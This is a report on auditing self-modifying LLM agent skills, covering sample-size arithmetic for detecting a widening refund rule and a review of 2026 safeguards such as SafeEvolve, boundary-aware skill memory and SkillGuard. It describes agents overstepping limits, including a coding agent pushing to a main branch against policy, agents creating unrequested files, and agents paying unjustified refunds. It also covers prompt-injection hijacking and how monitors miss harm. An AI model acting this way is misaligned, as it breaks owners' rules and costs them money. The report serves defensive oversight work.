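The run without the rule matters because an agent may do the same thing anyway. In *SelfEvoSkill*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a coding agent that sends its changes straight to a project's main branch, against the project's policy. A particular skill is a likely cause if the agent does this only when it has that skill, but there is little reason to blame the skill if the agent does it either way. Their system revises skills using pairs of runs, one with the skill and one without. When they replaced each pair with two runs that both had the skill, the average score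 on 89 tasks fell by 4.6 percentage points.

The auditor also has to compare what the agent did, not just whether it succeeded. In *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent on 49 tasks with and without a skill. The share of tests it passed was only 0.3 percentage points higher with a skill, but they found 522 signs that the skills had changed its behaviour, such as unrequested files and text copied from a skill into code where it didn't belong. Some of these may be due to chance, because two runs of the same agent differ anyway, and Zhou and colleagues note that pairing the runs doesn't remove this variation. Still, a success rate could easily miss an unrequested file, just as a customer rating misses an unjustified refund.

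### The calculation

In a random sample of conversations, the refund rule raises the average cost by only f × h, because most conversations contain no firing. In a sample made up entirely of firings, it raises the average by the full h. With h = £5, a standard deviation σ of £20, and the same 5% significance level and 80% power as before, the number of firings needed is

m = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/h² = 7.85 × 400/25 ≈ 126

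The log has to cover m/f episodes to collect m firings. With m = 126 and f = 0.1%, that is 126,000 episodes, compared with the 125.6 million that a random sample needs.

| f | Episodes needed, random sample | Firings to replay | Episodes needed, with a log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 125.6 million | 126 | 126,000 |
| 1% | 1.26 million | 126 | 12,600 |
| 5% | 50,200 | 126 | 2,520 |
| 20% | 3,140 | 126 | 630 |

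Using a log reduces the number of conversations needed by a factor of 1/f, which is 1,000 in the top row and only 5 in the bottom one. When firings are rare, a random sample contains few of them and the other conversations dilute their harm, so the required sample grows as 1/f². A log removes the dilution, but the auditor still has to wait for firings to occur, which means the number of conversations needed grows as 1/f.

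At 10,000 conversations a week, 126,000 episodes would take almost 13 weeks if f stayed at 0.1%. A spreading rule would reach 126 firings sooner. In the earlier example, where firings doubled every four weeks, the alarm came in week 5, after about 87 firings. Replaying those would give a little under a two-in-three chance of detecting the harm. The 126th firing would come in week 7, when the rule would have cost the company £630. By the time the monthly cost check would probably find the rule, it would have cost about £18,000.

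For the library with 50 alarms, replaying 126 firings twice for each flagged rule takes 12,600 runs. Doing the same for all 1,000 rules would take 252,000 runs, if every rule had fired often enough. If each of the five harmful rules did as much harm per firing as the refund rule, the audit would identify four of them on average. It would also wrongly label about one of the other 45 flagged rules as harmful, which is a reason to repeat the test before deleting any rule.

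### What the calculation assumes

To track harm, auditors have to be able to observe it. For the refund rule, they would have to check each payment against the company's policy, because the refund would look like an improvement in customer ratings.

For the replay to be valid, both runs need the same customer request, order data, tools and model, and the rest of the skill library must not change. Neither run should pay out real money. Keeping the conditions the same is easier for software tasks, where Gao and colleagues can restore the same files before each run, than for conversations. Once the agent gives a different answer, the customer's original reply no longer fits. The auditor can stop each replay when the agent decides whether to pay, or continue with a simulated customer, who may not behave like a real one.

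The figure of 126 pairs depends on how alike the two runs in each pair are. It is correct if the difference in cost between them has a standard deviation of £20, which is the case when half of the usual variation comes from the customer's problem, which both runs share, and half from chance within each run. If the runs varied independently, the auditor would need about 252 pairs. If the shared part were 90%, about 26 would be enough.

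The calculation also assumes that the rule causes the whole £5 loss. If the agent would have paid 60% of these refunds anyway, as the earlier retail test suggests it might, the rule adds only £2 each time it fires, and the number of pairs needed rises to 785. Counting unjustified refunds would then be better than comparing total costs. If the agent always paid with the rule and paid 60% of the time without it, about 20 pairs would be enough. Total cost is mainly useful when the auditor doesn't yet know what kind of harm to look for.

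### Four audit policies

The table compares auditing a random sample for harm, acting on growth alone, using the two-stage audit, and adding severity to the two-stage audit. The last policy moves rules with a large worst plausible harm up the queue, and requires a review of any rule that can do something irreversible the first time it fires.

| Policy | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
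| Harm only | Mild harm that is already common; severe harm that reviewers recognise, if the sample is large enough | Mild harm while it is still rare; any harm that reviewers mistake for success |
| Frequency only | Any rule that spreads, whether or not anyone recognises its harm | Severe harm at a steady frequency; changes in harm per firing; the difference between good and bad rules |
| Both, in two stages | Mild harm that is spreading, while it is still fairly rare | Severe harm at a steady frequency; harm that a replay can't reveal |
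| Severity-weighted | The same, plus dangerous actions and settings that the owner has listed, from the first firing | Severe harm that nobody anticipated; harm that a replay can't reveal |

The two-stage rows assume that the auditor counts behaviour as well as look-ups. A two-stage audit that counted only look-ups would also miss habits that spread through transcripts or training.

Audits should track both frequency and harm. For mild harms that spread, growth in frequency or breadth is better for choosing which rules to examine, and harm per firing is better for deciding what to do about them. A company whose agent can only give small refunds might manage with the two-stage audit alone. If the agent can delete accounts or advise patients, the company also needs the severity trigger, because serious harm could occur before a trend appears. The estimated advantage of the two-stage audit comes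 from arithmetic with invented costs, not a trial with a working agent, and it shrinks as replays become less faithful.

If even a careful replay can't reveal the harm, the auditor can still compare the cases where the rule now fires with the condition it had when the agent first saved it. This will show that a rule for parcels three days late now fires for dented boxes, though not whether the refunds do harm. The owner can then ask whether anyone intended the change.

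## Which designs keep a rule from widening?

An audit can only find a rule that has already started to spread. Developers can try to prevent the spread by changing what the agent saves, what a saved rule must contain, or what happens before the agent reuses a rule. Researchers tested several such designs in 2026. Most of them need a model or a score to detect the harm, and neither does in the refund example.

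### Discarding each rule after use

Wang and colleagues, who described error reproduction, built a memory system called Anti-Persistence that never stores a rule. It keeps a full record of each task and its outcome, plus a log of how the agent prepared for the task. When a new task arrives, the system takes four steps:

1. It looks up similar past tasks and chooses the kind of preparation that worked best on them, with some allowance for trying the others.
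2. It retrieves about five records that suit that kind of preparation.
3. It either gives the agent the records as they are or has a model turn them into guidance. The guidance may describe actions to imitate, an overall strategy or mistakes to avoid.
4. After the task, it saves the new record and deletes the guidance.

With Anti-Persistence, the agent writes each piece of guidance from the records instead of revising earlier guidance. If one review widens a rule, the next review therefore doesn't start from the wider version.

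Wang and colleagues tested three models on simulated household chores, online shopping and school science. Each agent learned from 500 tasks over ten rounds, then attempted separate test tasks with its memory frozen. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and task type, the success rate was 59.9% with Anti-Persistence, 53.5% when the agent stored only trajectories, 49.0% when it stored only rules and 40.6% for a basic agent with no memory. Stored rules therefore helped on average, but less than the trajectories they came from.

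A second comparison is more informative because its two versions differed only in whether they kept guidance after a task. Both could write guidance for the current task, but one then deleted it and the other stored it for later tasks. The figures are success rates.

| Model and test | Guidance discarded | Guidance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household chores | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
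| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household chores | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Discarding performed better in all four comparisons, though its advantage was much smaller with the stronger model. With stored guidance, Llama-4-Scout did slightly worse on the chores than it did with no memory (29.3%).

Screening rules before storing them was only a partial remedy. On the shopping test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 assess each new skill before it entered a store of rules, and success rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when they added the approved skills to Anti-Persistence as a permanent layer, success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. This test used one model, and they give no margins of error for it.

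The published figures work out at 9.3 model calls per task when guidance is written afresh, compared with 9.5 for stored trajectories and 10.2 for stored rules. These counts don't measure the length of each call, and an agent that gives up early also makes few calls. A more serious drawback of writing guidance afresh is that the agent can't keep a good rule either. If it discovers that checking the courier's tracking page prevents mistakes, it has to rediscover this from the records each time.

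The study measured task success, not harm or scope. Its design is a problem for the refund agent because guidance on strategy and on actions to imitate comes only from successful records, and conversations with an unjustified refund count as successes. A model that reads five transcripts ending in a £5 payment and a happy customer will probably recommend a £5 payment. The strategy prompt also tells the model to leave out details specific to one case, so the model could omit a three-day delay.

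Wang and colleagues acknowledge that errors can also still spread through the saved records. Anti-Persistence would therefore block one way the refund rule widens, but it would not stop a mild harm that the agent scores as a success. It would also leave an auditor with no stored rule to count. To address this, the owner could copy each piece of guidance into a log that the agent can't read, or count unrequested refunds directly.

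### Checking skills when the agent writes and reuses them

SafeEvolve, the safeguard Mao and colleagues propose, lets the agent keep its skills but checks them twice. When the agent proposes a new or revised skill, a component called the critic reads it with its lineage, gives it a risk score from 0 to 1, and marks any unsafe passages. Another component, the deleter, can remove those passages or narrow an over-general rule, but it can't add text. The repaired skill replaces the original only if it still loads and has a lower risk score. If two repair attempts fail, the original enters the library anyway, with its risk score attached.

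The second check happens when the agent reuses skills. The system ranks skills by their estimated usefulness minus their risk, so a risky skill is less likely to reach the agent. When a task ends in harm, the system adds to the harm count of every skill the agent retrieved for it. It retires a skill when its harm count or risk score gets too high, or when its usefulness gets too low.

Mao and colleagues tested this on OpenClaw with two methods of creating skills. Their benchmark has malicious tasks followed by harmless ones, and the figures cover the 150 harmless tasks in new sessions.

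| Version | Retrieved an unsafe skill | Did harm | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Same controls, guided only by usefulness | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw, a rule-based security tool | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve without retirement | 17.3% | 5.3% | 60.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

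SafeEvolve cut harm from 32 tasks to 6, but the agent completed 19 fewer tasks than with no safeguard. Mao and colleagues explain that some skills combine a useful workflow with an unsafe step, and a repair can remove steps that later tasks need.

The second version, SafeEvolve-UP, is designed to prevent this. The deleter has to preserve the skill's structure, and the system first tests the repaired skill on a small set of harmless tasks. If usefulness falls too far, the system restores the original skill and puts it in reversible quarantine. The system also ranks skills lower and quarantines them if they later do badly, before retiring them. These changes brought task completion back to 52.0%, while harm rose from 6 tasks to 8.

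However, SafeEvolve without retirement did equally well on harm and completed more tasks than SafeEvolve-UP. Retirement therefore seems to have reduced usefulness more than the repairs did. The last three versions differ in harm by only one or two tasks in 150, which could easily be luck, and the same is true of the gap between SafeEvolve and SecureClaw.

The version guided only by usefulness is the most relevant to harm that nobody recognises, because it had no information about safety. It still cut harm from 32 tasks to 12, perhaps because it dropped some harmful steps that the harmless tasks didn't need. That would not help with the refund rule, because usefulness measured by customer ratings would favour keeping the £5.

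SafeEvolve would probably miss the rule too. Its critic would have to classify "apologise and offer £5" as unsafe, which is much harder than spotting an instruction to send private files to an outside address. The rule's harm count would stay at zero as long as every refund looked like good service. Even if the critic flagged the rule, SafeEvolve-UP might reject the repair because removing the refund would lower customer ratings in the trial run, though the original rule would still go into quarantine.

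The limit on adding text doesn't guarantee that a rule won't widen, because deleting a condition can widen it too. If the rule is "when a parcel is more than three days late, offer £5", deleting "more than three days" makes it apply more often. The deleter would probably not make that cut, since it acts only on passages that the critic has marked as unsafe. But the limit applies only to the deleter, so the agent's own method for writing skills can still merge rules and drop conditions. If the critic doesn't mark the result as unsafe, SafeEvolve stores it unchanged.

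### Writing the limits into the skill

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Not to Imitate*, propose a format that puts a skill's limits next to its procedure. They call it boundary-aware skill memory. Each skill has seven fields. The goal, the procedure and the tools describe how to do the job, and the other four describe its limits:

- applicability conditions, which state when the procedure is suitable;
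- risk cues, which are signs that a similar-looking situation is unsafe for it;
- avoidance rules, which name actions or settings to avoid in particular circumstances;
- recovery notes, which suggest how to correct a failure.

A model writes the skill from a successful attempt and, where possible, a similar failed one. It uses the failed attempt only as evidence for the risk cues, avoidance rules and recovery notes. When the agent later proposes an action, a checker compares it with the limits of the retrieved skills and can block or revise it. This check can stop a rule from spreading when the agent is about to apply it to a situation that only resembles the original.

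Lin and colleagues tested whether ordinary skills encourage this mistake in cases where a retrieved skill seemed relevant but the task needed a different tool or none. Just before the model named a tool, they measured how strongly it favoured a wrong tool over the acceptable choices, using the difference in logits (the raw scores from which a model chooses its next word). The difference was 7.31 with no skills, 10.71 with two ordinary skills and 2.26 with two skills that stated their limits.

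Longer prompts explain part of that improvement. When the researchers padded the ordinary skills to the same length, the figure fell to 6.60 with irrelevant text and 5.14 with more procedural text. They then left the prompt unchanged but blocked the model's attention to the limits when it chose a tool, and its preference for the wrong tool rose by 3.45. Blocking attention to other passages did not have this effect, which is good evidence that the model was using the limits.

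They also tested whole tasks in AppWorld, the simulation of everyday apps. The figures are the percentage of 168 tasks completed.

| Model | No skills | Ordinary skills | Applicability conditions only | All limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.8 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3 | 46.4 | 53.6 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.5 | 66.1 | 60.1 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 35.1 | 53.0 | 53.0 | 54.8 |

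The full format did best with every model. Its largest gain was 23.8 percentage points, for Qwen3-14B compared with an agent with no skills. The gains over ordinary skills were smaller, from 1.8 to 10.7 points, and the largest model's gain amounted to only three tasks. On BFCL, which tests whether models call the right software functions, the format gained 0.1 to 5.1 points over ordinary skills.

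A rule widens when its condition widens, but writing the condition down was not enough by itself in these tests. In AppWorld, applicability conditions alone helped one model, hurt another and made no difference to the other two. On AgentDojo, which tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent, 10.5% of attacks succeeded against Qwen3-8B with conditions alone, compared with 10.0% with ordinary skills and 5.9% with all the limits. Lin and colleagues suggest that an injected instruction can appear to satisfy a condition. Qwen3-8B also completed less of its legitimate work on AgentDojo with all the limits (35.9%) than with no skills at all (41.0%).

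This design could keep the refund rule narrow even if nobody thought the refunds were harmful. If the skill requires the parcel to be more than three days late, the checker can block a payment for a dented box because the condition isn't met. It doesn't have to determine whether the payment is wrong.

The protection depends on the limits being right and staying right. The refund agent's failures are its badly rated conversations, and in many of those it probably refused to pay. A model drawing lessons from them might write "avoid refusing compensation to an upset customer", which would widen the rule. To save space, the program also shows the agent the limits only when they seem relevant to the situation. A condition about lateness may have little in common with a complaint about a dented box, so the agent might see the procedure without the condition, leaving only the checker to enforce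 it.

Lin and colleagues also built their library in advance from logged attempts, so their tests don't show whether limits survive repeated rewriting. If a background review changed the condition to "unhappy with a delivery", the checker would enforce the wider condition.

### Re-testing stored skills

A skill can also go wrong because something it depends on changes. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* describes SkillGuard, a monitor that looks for this. SkillGuard reads a skill and lists its contracts, meaning the outside facts that must remain true for the skill to work, such as a web address or a software version. It counts a version number as a contract when it appears in an installation command, but not when it appears in a passing comment. It then checks the contracts against known changes or against live sources such as software registries.

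Its warnings were reliable but incomplete. It found 76% of known changes with the best of five models and 24% with the worst, with no false alarms in either case. In a live test on 49 real skills, 22 of which were out of date, it correctly flagged 12, missed ten and wrongly flagged two. The warnings also made repairs easier. A model told which contract had failed fixed the skill in one attempt 78% of the time, compared with 10% when it was told only that the skill was out of date.

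SkillGuard would rarely catch a widening rule, because a rule can widen while every outside fact stays the same. Widening may even leave it with less to check. The original refund rule relies on the company's three-day limit, so SkillGuard might flag the rule if the company changed the limit to five days and SkillGuard had access to the policy. Once a rewrite removes the limit from the rule, SkillGuard has no contract to check. SkillGuard's developers also say that it does not verify whether a skill is correct, so a rule that was mildly harmful from the start would pass.

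### Checking scope without judging harm

When no checker recognises a harm, it is more promising to test first whether the rule has widened and assess harm later. Ding and colleagues propose a scope non-expansion rule that does this for permissions. Each saved record carries its scope, its history and a label marking it as revisable, replaceable or locked. Summarising or reorganising records must not change which decisions they can justify. A system that applied the same requirement to the situations in which a rule fires would reject a merger that turned a rule about late parcels into one about all unhappy customers.

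An owner could test for widening by running each edited rule on a fixed set of old conversations. Suppose the set contains ten conversations about late parcels, ten about misdeliveries and ten about dented boxes, and the original rule triggers refunds only in the ten about late parcels. If an edited version triggers refunds in 25 of the 30, the edit has widened the rule, even if people think the refunds are reasonable. The test would take 30 short runs per edit, and it would miss widening into situations outside the set.

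Testing edits would not stop a habit that spreads through copied transcripts, because each transcript is a new record, not an edit. Each copy would also have to keep the limits of the record it came from. In the earlier example with conversations on a line, copies that kept the first record's boundary at 2 could never have carried the refund to a customer at 5. The program would need to track reliably which record each conversation followed.

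Locking scope in this way also delays useful rules that need to widen. An agent that learned to check the tracking page for late parcels could not do the same for misdeliveries until someone approved the change. An owner with hundreds of rules might approve such requests without reading them closely, and the request to widen the refund rule would look as reasonable as the rest. A lock also doesn't reduce harm within a rule's original scope, where the refund rule does £50 of harm a week.
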